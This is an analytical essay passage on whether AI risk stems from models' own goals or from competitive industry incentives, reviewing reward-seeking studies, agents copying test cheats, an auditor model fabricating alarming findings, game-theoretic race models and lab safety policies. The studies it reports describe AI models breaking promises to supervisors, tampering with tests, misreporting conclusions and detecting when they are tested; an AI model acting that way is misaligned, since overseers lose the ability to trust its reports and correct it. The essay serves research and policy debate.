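Reward-seeking is hard to detect, because a model that aims to please its grader and a model that aims to do what its developer intended will act alike whenever the grader rewards the intended behaviour. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), from Apollo Research and OpenAI, separated the two by giving models false beliefs. They wrote thousands of fictional memos, articles and transcripts. In one set, the grader preferred single quotation marks in computer code and OpenAI's leadership preferred double ones. In the other set, the preferences were reversed. The researchers trained one copy of a model on each set and then gave both copies ordinary programming work. If each copy used the quotation marks that its documents attributed to the grader, the model was favouring the grader's preference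 over the leadership's.

To check the method, the researchers trained three versions of an open model to please the grader, users and OpenAI's leadership respectively. The method identified the right party in most cases. The exception was the version trained to please users, which leaned slightly towards the grader in three of the four kinds of task.

They then applied the method to four snapshots of o3, taken from early to late in a single training run that aimed at capability and included no safety training. For each snapshot they trained 36 copies and tested them on 14 sets of coding tasks. The later snapshots sided more with the grader, whether it conflicted with users, OpenAI's leadership or an invented European law. Preferences changed much less when the conflict was between two other parties, so the later snapshots had become more responsive to the grader specifically, rather than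 to authority in general.

Quotation marks are harmless, so the team ran the same test on honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, then received a task it could complete only by breaking the promise. One copy of the model had learned that the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, and the other had learned the reverse. Each figure comes from about 300 trials.

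| Snapshot of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader supposedly rewarded finishing | Broke it when the grader supposedly rewarded honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late snapshot broke its promise at close to the same 87% rate before it had seen any of the invented documents, so telling it that dishonesty pays did not cause that rate. Learning that the grader rewarded honesty did change its behaviour. A second test, which tempted the model to falsify reports to a regulator, also produced a much larger gap in the late snapshot than in the early one.

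Of these results, this one most strongly supports the rogue-AI account. The late snapshot often did what it expected the grader to reward, even when it had learned that its developer's leadership wanted the opposite, and in some cases it described the conflict in its written reasoning. The design also addresses much of the British critics' complaint about controls, since the two copies differed only in what they had learned about who wanted which behavior.

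Still, the snapshots had no safety training, so the percentages do not describe the o3 that customers used. The trend comes from one training run, and the tasks were short. Seeking reward is also very different from seeking power. A model that becomes honest when the grader values honesty is in one sense easy to steer, but problems arise when nobody is grading or when the grader can't tell good work from work that only looks good. Højmark and colleagues add that a model might please its grader only to protect some other aim, and would have no reason to continue once the grader could no longer affect it. Their test can't distinguish that model from one that values reward for its own sake.

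Newer systems show signs of the same tendency, some of which Højmark and colleagues collect. The independent evaluator METR recorded a higher rate of cheating by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested in the same setup. Anthropic monitored the internal activity of Claude Opus 4.8 during training and found signs that the model was aware of a grader in about 5% of sampled episodes, including cases where neither the task nor the model's written reasoning mentioned one.

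### Why varied training may make it worse

Thorstad expects that training a model on more kinds of task will make misdirected goals rarer. This is probably right for a program that hoards keys, because most tasks contain no keys. The same reasoning does not apply to a model that has learned to please the grader, because every training task has a grader.

In *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (Apollo Research, 2026), Teun van der Weij and colleagues from Apollo, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research offer a mathematical framework to explain why some traits become more common during reinforcement learning. The framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, is meant to measure the training pressures behind each change. It predicts that, with a fixed amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work across many tasks, such as reward-seeking.

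Suppose a developer can run only 1,000 rounds of practice, split evenly between kinds of task. If there are ten kinds, a trick that works in only one of them can be reinforced in 100 rounds. If there are 500 kinds, it can be reinforced in only two. Considering what the grader will check may help in all 1,000 rounds in both cases, so adding more kinds of task weakens the narrow tricks but not this general one.

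An earlier post, *Physics of RL*, reached a similar conclusion with a toy model. The less inclined a model is to think about reward at the start, the more varied its training has to be before such thinking becomes dominant. Each tenfold drop in the initial inclination can be offset by multiplying the variety by a roughly constant factor. In this toy model, if the variety of training keeps growing, making reward-seeking rare at the start only delays the problem.

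Readers of *Physics of RL* noticed a gap in the argument. A variety of tasks favours whatever transfers well, including harmless skills such as arithmetic and general reasoning, and perhaps a general habit of doing what people meant. Reward-seeking prevails only if it transfers better than honest skills can be learned. Højmark and colleagues suspect that honest habits have no built-in advantage, because a model that correctly predicts what its grader will reward can score just as well as one that shares its developer's intentions.

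If the prediction holds for the largest models, it counts in favour of the rogue-AI account. A university or public laboratory building a generally capable system would also train it on many kinds of task, so it would face the same pressure towards reward-seeking even if it had no customers.

### Cheating that spreads between agents

Companies increasingly put agents to work in teams, where one agent reads what another has done. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (2026), Vaid, a researcher at Harvard Business School, tested how this affects cheating in 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test, which no correct program could pass. The instructions forbade cheating on the tests, so an honest agent had to report the fault or accept failure.

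When agents running on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, 33% cheated in the first round, before any had seen a teammate's work. Vaid traced the difference to one sentence in the teams' instructions, which stated that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. Thirty of 68 lone agents cheated when given that sentence, compared with 4 of 68 team agents when it was left out.

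The cheating then spread. Agents could open a shared record of their teammates' work, with each piece marked accepted or rejected. Of those who saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. A separate experiment varied the number of accepted cheats shown, with 78 agents in each condition.

| Model | No accepted cheat | One | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
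| GPT-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

Catching the cheat only partly stopped other agents from copying it. When Vaid added a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance, copying fell from 96% to 68%. In another experiment, an AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents who saw them went on to cheat. Vaid suggests that agents may treat the word "accepted" as permission, or that the record may simply show them a method that works. Both explanations are probably right, since the reversal reduced copying but most agents still copied the cheat.

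Warnings reduced cheating more. With one cheater in the team and no warning, 61 of 80 agents cheated. One warning from an honest agent cut this to 12, and two warnings cut it to 2. When the system had already accepted the cheat, a warning had much less effect, and 82% of agents still cheated.

Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, each network containing one planted cheater, and let every agent see the work of six neighbours. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the rest. But when the networks moved to a new problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule. In a smaller experiment, the habit carried over within a single conversation. After an accepted cheat on the first problem, 70% of agents cheated on the next one, compared with 32% of those that started with an empty record. Most of that difference disappeared when a fresh agent took over using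 only written notes.

The same model, with the same weights, was mostly honest in one setting and almost always dishonest in another, depending on what the people running the system had let through. This doesn't look much like an AI system with a secret purpose, and an investigator of corporate fraud would find the pattern familiar. The worrying part for the rogue-AI account is that testing a model alone could badly underestimate what it will do around others.

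Unlike the other models, Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it could see an accepted cheat. A better-trained model can therefore avoid this kind of cheating, which suggests that the technology did not make the other models' cheating inevitable. The ranking may not hold elsewhere, though. Vaid notes that Hu and colleagues found an earlier Claude model copying its teammates' hacks far more often than OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did. Vaid's tasks were also all programming problems with a single faulty test, and in most of the experiments the first cheat was planted.

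### Telling the method from the market

The o3 results show that a model acquired a goal its developer did not choose, most likely from reinforcement learning. Supporters of the industry-incentive account can accept this and argue that OpenAI was racing competitors when it trained o3, so it used the graders it had time to build. Supporters of the rogue-AI account can reply that any grader has flaws, however much time a developer has to build it.

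Reward hacking evidently does not require commercial pressure. Redwood Research, which was studying the problem and had no product to ship, trained two open models on programming tasks and rewarded them only for passing the tests. Both learned to tamper with the tests. Højmark and colleagues measured how much the grader's supposed preference affected each model's coding style, before and after this training. The average effect rose from 33 to 86 percentage points for one model and from 2 to 15 for the other. But Redwood left the tests open to tampering, so its models do not show what happens when a developer does its best to prevent cheating.

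*Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning* (Rosu and Wang, 2026) describes an Anthropic project to train a model that could investigate other models and find their hidden faults. The researchers first rewarded findings that looked concerning, and also tried rewarding the auditor for detecting a fault they had planted. The auditor hacked both rewards, by manufacturing alarming findings or announcing conclusions it had not established. The researchers then had a judge compare pairs of investigations, which proved harder to exploit, and mixed in models with no planted fault to keep false alarms low. Even a project devoted to safety ran into reward hacking, but its researchers noticed the problem and took the time to look for a better reward, which competition is supposed to discourage.

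The method can also instil good behaviour. In *Beneficial Trait RL*, Samyani and Jozdien (2026) repeated an OpenAI experiment that used reinforcement learning to reward traits such as truthfulness. One small open model improved on tests of alignment, including in subjects outside its training, but the gains on other models were much weaker. In *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas*, Zhong (2026) let a very small model score its own answers. Sixty runs from the same starting point produced sixty somewhat different characters, including a Party loyalist and a lover of the universe. Zhong calls it a toy project, but it illustrates how far training can drift when no company or anyone else decides what to reward.

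*Alignment by Socialization* (2026) describes training with a mathematical model that includes only how often each action earns a reward in each situation, not who gives the reward or why. If that description is right, a company and a charity that used identical graders on identical tasks would get the same kind of AI model. Commercial pressure could then matter only by changing what earns a reward or what the developer does before and after training, such as how long it spends looking for flaws.

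If a company and a non-profit laboratory were given the same starting model, computing budget, tasks and graders, finding equal reward-seeking in both would be weak evidence about the industry, because fixing the graders would remove the main route by which competition could do harm. A better experiment would give many teams the same starting model and budget but let them build their own graders. Half the teams, chosen at random, would compete for a prize for the first to reach a certain level of ability. The others would have no rivals and no deadline. An outside group would then run the promise-breaking test on every model.

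If the gap for the unhurried teams' models also grew from about 16 points to about 78, the method would be the main problem, and removing competition would not solve it. If their gap stayed near 16 while the racing teams' gap grew, competition would be the main problem. A result in between would measure how much each contributes, at least for models of that size, but the same proportions might not hold for a system capable of recognising the test.

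## How competition lowers safety, in a formal model

No one has yet compared hurried teams with unhurried ones, so economic theory is the clearest guide to how a race affects developers. The industry-incentive account needs such a theory because it makes a counterintuitive claim, that companies may race fast even if all their managers would prefer a slower race.

Some of those managers have described the problem themselves. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) starts from an exchange at the World Economic Forum in January 2026. Demis Hassabis, chief executive of Google DeepMind, was on stage with Amodei and was asked whether he would advocate a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too. Hassabis said, "I think so." Amodei said he would prefer that as well, but that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get.

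*Against racing to AGI* describes the usual model of this problem, the *prisoner's dilemma*, before arguing that it misdescribes the AI race. Two developers each choose whether to race. If both hold back, each scores 3, and if both race, each scores 2. If only one races, it scores 4 and the other scores 0. Racing scores higher whatever the other developer does, so both race and get 2 each when they could have had 3. The cause is an externality. When one developer starts racing while the other holds back, it gains one point and the other loses three, but it has no reason to take that loss into account.

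### A small model, worked through

The model below is an illustration. Its rules are chosen for simplicity, and none of its numbers come from real companies.

In the model, several firms race to build a powerful AI system. Each has one unit of effort and puts a share *x* into speed and the rest, 1 − *x*, into safety. A firm's chance of winning is its speed divided by the total speed of all the firms. The winner's system causes a disaster with probability *x*, so a firm that spent 30% of its effort on speed has a 30% chance of causing a disaster if it wins. Winning without a disaster is worth *V*, and any other outcome is worth nothing.

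Suppose five firms all start out very careful, with only 1% of their effort on speed. Each has a 20% chance of winning, and the risk of disaster is 1%. If one firm doubles its speed to 2%, it has two of the six units of speed in the race, so its chance of winning rises to 33%. The risk from its system also doubles, but only to 2%. The firm therefore has a strong incentive to speed up, and so do the other four.

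The firms stop speeding up when a little more speed costs each of them as much as it gains. Write *n* for the number of firms and suppose they all choose the same *x*. A small increase in one firm's speed raises its chance of winning at the rate (*n* − 1)/(*n*²*x*), and a win is worth (1 − *x*)*V* on average. The increase also makes its system more dangerous, which costs the firm *V* in the one case in *n* where it wins. Setting the gain equal to the cost gives

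$$\frac{n-1}{n^2x}\,(1-x)\,V=\frac{V}{n}\quad\Longrightarrow\quad x=\frac{n-1}{2n-1}$$

With two firms, *x* is 33%. With five it is 44%, and it approaches 50% as the number of firms grows. Because every firm chooses the same *x*, this is also the probability of disaster. If all five firms could commit to keeping *x* near zero, each would still have a one-in-five chance of winning, with almost no risk of disaster.

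The answer does not depend on *V*. A bigger prize makes winning more attractive but also gives the winner more to lose from a disaster, and in this version the two effects cancel exactly.

Now suppose that a disaster also costs every firm an amount *D*, whichever firm causes it. The cost of a little more speed, on the right of the equation, becomes (*V* + *D*)/*n*, and the result is

$$x=\frac{n-1}{2n-1+nD/V}$$

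| Number of firms | No shared loss | Shared loss equal to the prize | Shared loss ten times the prize |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 33% | 20% | 4% |
| 5 | 44% | 29% | 7% |
| 10 | 47% | 31% | 8% |
| Very many | 50% | 33% | 8% |

A shared loss makes the firms more careful, but much less careful than they would be if each had to count all of it. With five firms, the danger from each unit of speed that one firm adds raises their combined loss by *D*, but that firm bears only a fifth of the increase. The calculation omits the public's losses, which may be far larger than the firms'.

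The prize matters again in this version, because the risk depends on how large the prize is relative to the loss. With five firms, the risk would rise from 29% to 42% if the prize grew from the size of the loss to ten times that.

Firms can even expect a net loss from taking part in the race. When the loss from a disaster equals the prize, two firms can each expect a gain, while three expect to break even. With five, each firm expects to lose a seventh of *V*, but a firm that dropped out while the others continued would expect to lose two-sevenths, since it would still suffer any disaster and could no longer win.

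The model assumes that firms lose nothing by delaying, so they would ideally move extremely slowly, which real investors would not accept. More importantly, it assumes that safety effort works, so a firm that devotes 90% of its effort to safety gets a system that is 90% safe. Yudkowsky and Soares, who expect even a careful team to fail with present methods, would reject that assumption. If they are right, competition would determine when the disaster came and which firm caused it, but would have little effect on whether it came. The model also doesn't specify what kind of disaster the winner causes. It could well be a system that escapes its makers' control.

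The result also depends heavily on how much speed matters in the contest. In the version without a shared loss, a firm that doubles its speed doubles its weight in the race, and five firms settle at 44%. If doubling its speed multiplied its weight by only about 1.4, the five firms would settle at 29%. If it multiplied its weight by four, they would settle at 62%. A market where customers will switch to a better product a year later is therefore much less dangerous than one where the first firm takes everything, even with the same number of competitors.

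### Whether more rivals always mean more risk

In most published models, a race lowers safety, but the models differ on what happens when another competitor joins. The best-known early model is in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013). Each team has a random level of ability and chooses how many precautions to take. A team's score is its ability minus its precautions, and the team with the highest score builds the first AI. The model also includes *enmity*, which measures how much a team minds a rival's success, from zero (it doesn't care who wins) to one (it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster).

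When no team knows anyone's ability, including its own, the chance of disaster comes out as

$$1-\frac{\mu}{en}$$

Here *n* is the number of teams, *e* is enmity and *μ* is how widely ability varies, relative to the most a team can gain by dropping all its precautions. If the fraction exceeds one, the risk is zero. With *μ* at one and full enmity, the risk is 50% with two teams and 80% with five. Halving the enmity eliminates the risk with two teams and cuts it to 60% with five. Reducing enmity can therefore lower the risk as much as reducing the number of teams.

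Armstrong and colleagues also found a case where extra teams help. When each team knows only its own ability, and ability matters far more to winning than cutting corners does, only weak teams choose low safety. The more teams there are, the less likely it is that a weak one wins. With *μ* at ten and full enmity, their formula gives a risk of about 1.3% for two teams and 0.5% for five. This exception is not very comforting, since it applies where the risk was already small.

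*Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025) describes a different exception. In its model, every competitor ends up with a working technology, and the least restrained competitor determines the chance of catastrophe, whether or not it wins. A single developer would be safest. Two are usually the worst case, at least when the prize is small compared with the catastrophe, and each additional rival makes the competitors less reckless, because a small advantage is less likely to decide who wins in a crowded field. Going from two competitors to five cuts the gain from a small relaxation of safety by about a third.

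In the worked model above, the gain from recklessness also shrinks as rivals are added, but so does the cost to the firm, because its recklessness matters only if it wins, and it wins less often. In Polborn's model, a reckless firm can cause the catastrophe even if it loses, so the cost hardly shrinks and having more rivals makes firms more careful. Which model fits AI better depends on whether the runner-up's system is dangerous too. It probably is if several companies run systems of similar ability at once.

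Polborn's main historical example is a rivalry with Nazi Germany rather than competition in a market. Physicists on the Manhattan Project worried that an atomic bomb might set fire to the atmosphere. Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders, said he would not go ahead if the chance was more than about three in a million. The calculated chance was slightly lower, and the project continued. Polborn considers that precision a fantasy, because the serious doubt was whether the physicists had the right theory, and no calculation within the theory could settle that.

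*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), another paper Polborn co-wrote, reaches a gloomier conclusion about the number of firms. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as people. In the model, firms divide scarce resources between speed and safety. Splitting a fixed pool among more firms shifts resources towards speed, which raises both total speed and the chance that AGI, once it arrives, ends in catastrophe.

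Like the worked model, theirs has a critical number of firms. The firms expect a net benefit from AGI only when there are fewer of them than that, yet they race even when there are more. Dziuda explains, in an account from the University of Chicago's Harris School of Public Policy (2026), that a firm would suffer the catastrophe whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win. Extra money or computing power always speeds up development, but when the number of firms is below the critical number, it can also reduce the danger, because the firms spend some of it on safety. A government that rationed computing power in such a market could therefore increase the danger.

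Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models a race between AI labs over the period in which AI systems go from automating software engineering for AI to surpassing human scientists in every field. In the model, the risk of catastrophe over that period is 53% with two labs, 75% with three, and 81% with four or five. Three racing labs finish in 18 months. If a single rule set the pace for all three to maximise their joint profit, they would take 69 months and the risk would fall to 6%.

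These figures are quite uncertain because they depend on assumptions. The 75% comes from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan set the strength of competition so that three labs would devote half their computing power to research. The comparison between regimes is more informative than any single percentage, as is the result when each lab adds its own fixed amount of danger. Individual labs may then slow down as more join, but the total risk still rises in every case calculated, up to five labs, because there are more dangerous systems.

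Gan also tries to separate two parts of competition, the prize for being ahead and the fact that each lab bears only part of the danger it creates. Removing the prize lowers the risk in the model from 75% to 12%. Keeping the prize but making each lab count all the danger from its own research lowers it only to 33%. Neither part alone produces the full race, because a lab that ignores most of the danger sees less risk in each month of lead it gains.

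Gan also finds that labs would have no incentive to race, however many there were, if they all published their findings about capabilities immediately. None could get ahead, and they would slow to the pace of the common rule. Real open-source releases are late and partial, and foreign rivals can read them, so this condition is more useful for understanding what drives the race than as a proposal.

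### Whether a bigger disaster deters anyone

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that firms will keep racing even when the potential disaster is bad enough that we might expect them to stop. Tan calls the conditions in which they race at an expected loss the "suicide region".

Two rivals, which could be countries or companies, are deciding whether to deploy AGI. The one that deploys pays a cost *I*. With probability *π* the system is safe and the leader collects a prize *V*, and otherwise both sides suffer a loss *D*. If the winner takes everything, the payoffs are

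$$\text{Leader}=\pi V-(1-\pi)D-I\qquad\text{Follower}=-(1-\pi)D$$

A rival prefers to lead whenever leading has the higher payoff. The disaster term is the same whether or not the rival leads, so it cancels, leaving the condition *πV* > *I*.

For example, suppose deployment costs 10, the prize is 20, the system is 80% likely to be safe, and a disaster costs each side 100. Leading is then worth 16 − 20 − 10, or −14, while following is worth −20. Each side expects to lose whether it leads or follows, but would still rather lead. Raising the cost of disaster to 1,000 makes both outcomes far worse but leaves the gap between them at 6.

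Tan adds that a rival has a further reason to hurry if it trusts its own safety work more than its opponent's. In the same example, if each side thinks its own system is 80% likely to be safe and the other's only 70%, the incentive to lead rises by another 10 points. This extra incentive grows with the size of the disaster, so the people most afraid of AI could be the most eager to build it first.

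The algebra is right, but the follower's payoff rests on the strong assumption that the other side has already deployed. Waiting then can't make the disaster less likely, so the size of the disaster doesn't affect the decision. In the worked model, where a firm's own choices affect the danger, a larger shared loss does make the firms more careful. *Against racing to AGI* argues similarly that a country may be justified in racing if its opponent is certain to race, but that this isn't certain, and that each country's conduct influences the other's.

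Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, allow for that influence. In their model, two firms can change speed at any time and see each other do so, while safety knowledge advances at a steady rate. Disaster is possible only when the more capable firm gets ahead of what safety research can handle. If the danger from getting ahead is low, both firms race. If it is high, racing is no longer stable, and two firms that are both at the limit of what is safe can reach a stable arrangement in which they advance only as fast as safety knowledge does. At intermediate levels of danger, either outcome can be stable, so which one occurs depends heavily on what each firm expects the other to do.

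Fudenberg and Koh reach nearly the opposite conclusion from Tan, because in their model a rival that also fears disaster can see a firm's restraint and match it. In Tan's end-game, the rival deploys and the contest ends. In Fudenberg and Koh's earlier model, both firms may race until disaster is certain if each thinks its rival may be the kind that never stops and news of a stop travels slowly.

This also helps explain why two models disagree about openness. Armstrong and colleagues found that information makes the race more dangerous. In their example with two teams, full enmity and *μ* at one, the risk rises from 50% to 67% once the teams learn their own abilities. Fudenberg and Koh found that hiding capabilities makes restraint harder to sustain, because a firm can build up a secret lead before its rival reacts. Armstrong's teams choose their precautions only once, so they can use information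 only to judge how much risk they need to take. Firms that interact repeatedly can use it to check whether their rivals are still showing restraint. Since AI companies release new systems repeatedly, Fudenberg and Koh's model seems closer to their situation, at least until one company believes that the next release will end the contest.

### The case that markets reward safety

None of these models includes customers who refuse to buy dangerous products. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, all then at OpenAI, begin *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) with the ordinary economics of product safety, which is more optimistic. Customers who can tell safe products from unsafe ones pay less for the unsafe ones or avoid them. A company that sells something harmful loses its reputation, and may also face lawsuits and stricter regulation. A company that expects to deal with the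 same customers and regulators for many years therefore has a strong financial reason to be careful.

Askell and colleagues also question whether being first is worth so much. Companies that enter a market later can copy the leader's research, learn what customers want and wait for the rules to settle, and some studies find that these benefits often outweigh the leader's advantage. AI development may also have no end point at which one company has won. Many people in these companies also care about what their products do. Askell and colleagues treat companies as pure profit-seekers to examine a bad case, and they warn that talking about companies this way can help to make it true.

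This argument is persuasive for everyday faults. A company whose AI agent deletes a customer's files will lose that customer, and making the agent more reliable is much the same as making it better. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) therefore predicts that fierce competition will produce considerable investment in safety for many types of accident, but argues that frontier developers neglect catastrophic risks that are very unlikely in any given year.

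The argument about AI catastrophe concerns that exception, where the market's protections weaken. Customers learn about ordinary faults by experiencing them or reading about them. Suppose one company's system has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a disaster each year and a competitor's has a 1 in 1,000,000 chance. After ten years, there is a 99% probability that the more dangerous system has caused no disaster. Buyers can't tell the two apart by reputation, and they have no means of inspecting a model that its own makers do not fully understand.

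Even a customer who knew the risk might not pay to avoid it, because most of the victims of a disaster would be other people. Askell and colleagues cite a 2018 recall of more than 8,000 Volkswagens with a possible brake fault, which endangered pedestrians as well as the drivers who had chosen the cars. In a catastrophe, the buyer would suffer only a tiny share of the harm, and choosing the safer product would not reduce that share if everyone else chose the cheaper one.

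Lawsuits are a limited deterrent because a company cannot lose more than it has. A company worth $500 billion that caused $10 trillion of damage could pay for only a twentieth of it. In the worked model, five firms would cut the risk to 1% only if a disaster cost each of them about 78 times the prize. Regulation works better because a regulator can require tests before anything goes wrong, though it has to know what to test for.

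The worst disasters restore the incentive in one respect, because an executive who believed that a system might kill everyone would have a personal reason to be careful that no bankruptcy law could limit. Askell and colleagues list a large shared loss among the conditions they think make cooperation easier, and AI may meet that condition. But they also list trust, little to lose from being the only one to cooperate, and little to gain from cheating. A race with a huge prize for the winner makes all three harder to achieve. Market incentives therefore probably make AI products safer in the ways customers notice, and do much less to prevent a disaster that has never happened.

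### When the buyers compete

AI developers' customers compete with one another too. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that this competition could be enough for humanity to lose control of the future, even if no AI system rebels and no developer is reckless.

Two hypothetical banks use AI to assess loans. One has an employee review every decision, which takes a day, while the other lets the system decide in seconds. Borrowers prefer the faster answer and lower fees, so the cautious bank must do the same or lose business. The same happens with hiring, investment and the choice of suppliers. In this way, people could stop running banks even though no manager decided that they should and every system did what its bank wanted.

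Other pressures also favour replacing workers with AI. An AI system can be copied, while an employee takes years to train. Governments tax and regulate human labour heavily and AI labour hardly at all. Once people expect a job to disappear, they stop learning how to do it, which speeds up the replacement.

Kulveit and colleagues think this matters because economies and governments serve people partly because they depend on them. In the United States, wages make up about 60% of national income, and consumer spending is about 70% of the economy. People get most of their money by doing work that companies need, and companies have to please them to get them to spend it. A state funded by taxes on workers also has a reason to listen to them. If AI did the work and generated the tax revenue, these incentives would weaken, even if people kept voting and shopping as before.

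In the milder version of the outcome, people grow richer but have less and less say in what the economy produces. In the harsher version, AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy until people struggle to afford necessities. People might notice and try to stop the change, but companies that profit from it would use their wealth to influence politics and public opinion, which would weaken the institutions people would need to resist it.

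The argument requires AI to become a better substitute for people in nearly every role, including the new ones that past technologies created for displaced workers. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they assume uninterrupted technological progress. People who still owned the companies and made the laws also might not let themselves lose control of both over decades. Pensioners keep considerable political power without working, although their countries still depend on other people's work.

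Gradual disempowerment, though, extends the race model by showing that the mechanism can operate without a disaster. Each bank that removes its reviewers gets the savings, while everyone shares the loss of human influence. Better alignment would not help, because the systems are already obedient, and it might make things worse by giving the banks one less reason to hesitate. Weaker commercial pressure would help, though competing armies and governments would face similar pressure.

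### What the industry-incentive account predicts

If the account is right, developers should take more risks when rivals are close behind. The exceptions above suggest that the number of rivals is only a crude measure of how close they are. In the version of Armstrong and colleagues' model where every team knows the others' abilities, the leader's caution depends only on its lead over the second-place team and the enmity between teams. So a company should test its systems for longer when it has a large lead than after a competitor catches up. If developers were equally careful whatever the size of their lead, that would be evidence against the account.

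Developers are also likely to take more risk when the prize is larger relative to what they stand to lose. If two products are equally dangerous, the one that might win a whole market is likely to be released more hastily than the one that would bring in a little extra revenue.

Changing the incentives should reduce harm without any scientific advance in alignment, but the models differ on how much one company can do alone. According to the Harris School of Public Policy, Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors find that a firm that can convincingly commit to caution should lead its competitors to slow down too. In Gan's main case, a small slowdown by one of three labs has no effect on the other two, and a large one makes them slow only part of the way. A rule that binds every lab works much better in Gan's model, provided it covers speed. When Gan has every lab raise the share of its computing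 power that it uses for safety from 5% to 25%, the labs use some of the added safety to go faster, and the risk falls only from 75% to about 54%.

This gives companies a selfish reason to ask for regulation, since a rule that applied to all of them would spare them the choice between caution and keeping up with competitors. A chief executive who warns of catastrophe while spending billions on the next AI system may therefore be sincere, but the formal models provide no way to distinguish sincere executives from insincere ones.

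The two accounts differ most clearly in what they predict about warnings. If the rogue-AI account is right, some of the worst failures should surprise careful people, whereas in a race people see the danger and go ahead anyway. Tan expects even a serious accident to change little, because the winner would still take everything. In Fudenberg and Koh's models, an accident could persuade rivals that the danger is high enough to slow down together. On either view of the race, investigators should often find after a harm that somebody in the company had noticed the problem, as Uber's engineers knew that they had switched off the brake, but that meeting a deadline or beating a competitor had mattered more.

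## What AI companies did when safety and competition conflicted

Jan Leike's resignation from OpenAI in May 2024 fits the prediction that somebody inside a company will have noticed the problem. Leike co-led a team that OpenAI had set up in 2023 to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. The company had promised the team a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then. When he left, Leike wrote on X that the team had sometimes struggled to get enough computing power, and that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". He joined Anthropic later that month.

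Leike could see how OpenAI divided its resources, but he was also a party to a dispute about them. The companies' written policies are better evidence, because the companies stated there in advance what they would do if competitors were less careful.

### Promises that depend on competitors

OpenAI uses its Preparedness Framework to decide which safeguards a dangerous model needs. In its April 2025 revision, OpenAI wrote that "we may adjust our requirements" if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the danger had really changed and announce the adjustment publicly. It would also have to judge that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

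Suppose, for illustration, that one careless developer's model raises the chance of a major cyberattack this year from 1% to 10%. A second unguarded model might raise it only to 11%, because attackers already have what they need. The second developer can truthfully say that dropping its safeguards adds little risk, and so can the third and the fourth. But if the first developer restored its safeguards, the danger would hardly fall, because attackers could use the other models. OpenAI's promise to stay more careful than its competitor limits this decline in safeguards, but the least careful company still influences everyone else's standard.

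In September 2023, Anthropic said that its Responsible Scaling Policy would require it to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety procedures could not keep up. In October 2024, it added an exception, writing that it might lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a dangerous threshold without equivalent ones.

In the third version of the policy, from February 2026, Anthropic went further and separated the measures it would take on its own from those it thought the whole industry needed. It replaced the general promise to pause with nonbinding public safety goals and with regular reports on the risks of its models. It would still delay development if it thought that it was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant.

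The change is reasonable in some respects, since a company that stops alone may only let a less careful one take the lead, and detailed risk reports could help governments write rules that bind everybody. But a promise to delay only when ahead gives the least protection when the race is closest, much as in Armstrong and colleagues' model. These revisions are good evidence for the industry-incentive account because both companies named their competitors' behaviour as a reason to do less.

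### A resignation over the race

On 8 September 2026, the researcher Jacob Coxon said on X that he was leaving Anthropic and the AI industry. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, most recently on *pretraining*, the stage in which a model learns from a large amount of text. According to the Associated Press's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026), he wrote that the two companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. Anthropic had recently said it was acting to "prioritize safety over speed when the two are in tension".

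*An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Coxon thought both companies' safety work was inadequate to the pressure around it, though he did not accuse either of faking it. Researchers could see the hazards but carried on because they believed a competitor would move faster if they stopped. Coxon also thought private companies should not be deciding alone whether to develop such systems.

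The next day he told the news site Axios that people under pressure to race have to "cut corners" or leave out parts of their oversight, Mills (2026) reports in *Scoop*. But he said that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, and that his concern was about the future. He thought that fear of OpenAI and of China sometimes became "excessive paranoia", which helped people justify pushing ahead.

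His remark about cutting corners is therefore a prediction about Anthropic, where he had worked for only four months. The admission makes him more believable, since someone with a grudge would have had little reason to volunteer it. He also left two months before he would have received his Anthropic shares. He still had shares in OpenAI, but he had criticised that company just as harshly.

Coxon sees danger in both autonomous systems and the industry's incentives. He expects AI systems that can "hack anything" and acquire real power, and he told Axios that models detecting when people are testing them is already "just a daily fact" of the work. According to Mills, Coxon quit because of the combination of models that are harder to monitor and pressure to win.

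Dangerous model behavior and hurried oversight make each other worse. Suppose a model tries something dangerous ten times a year. Careful oversight that catches nine of the attempts lets one through, while hurried oversight that catches half lets five through. If the model never tried anything dangerous, the hurry would do no harm of this kind.

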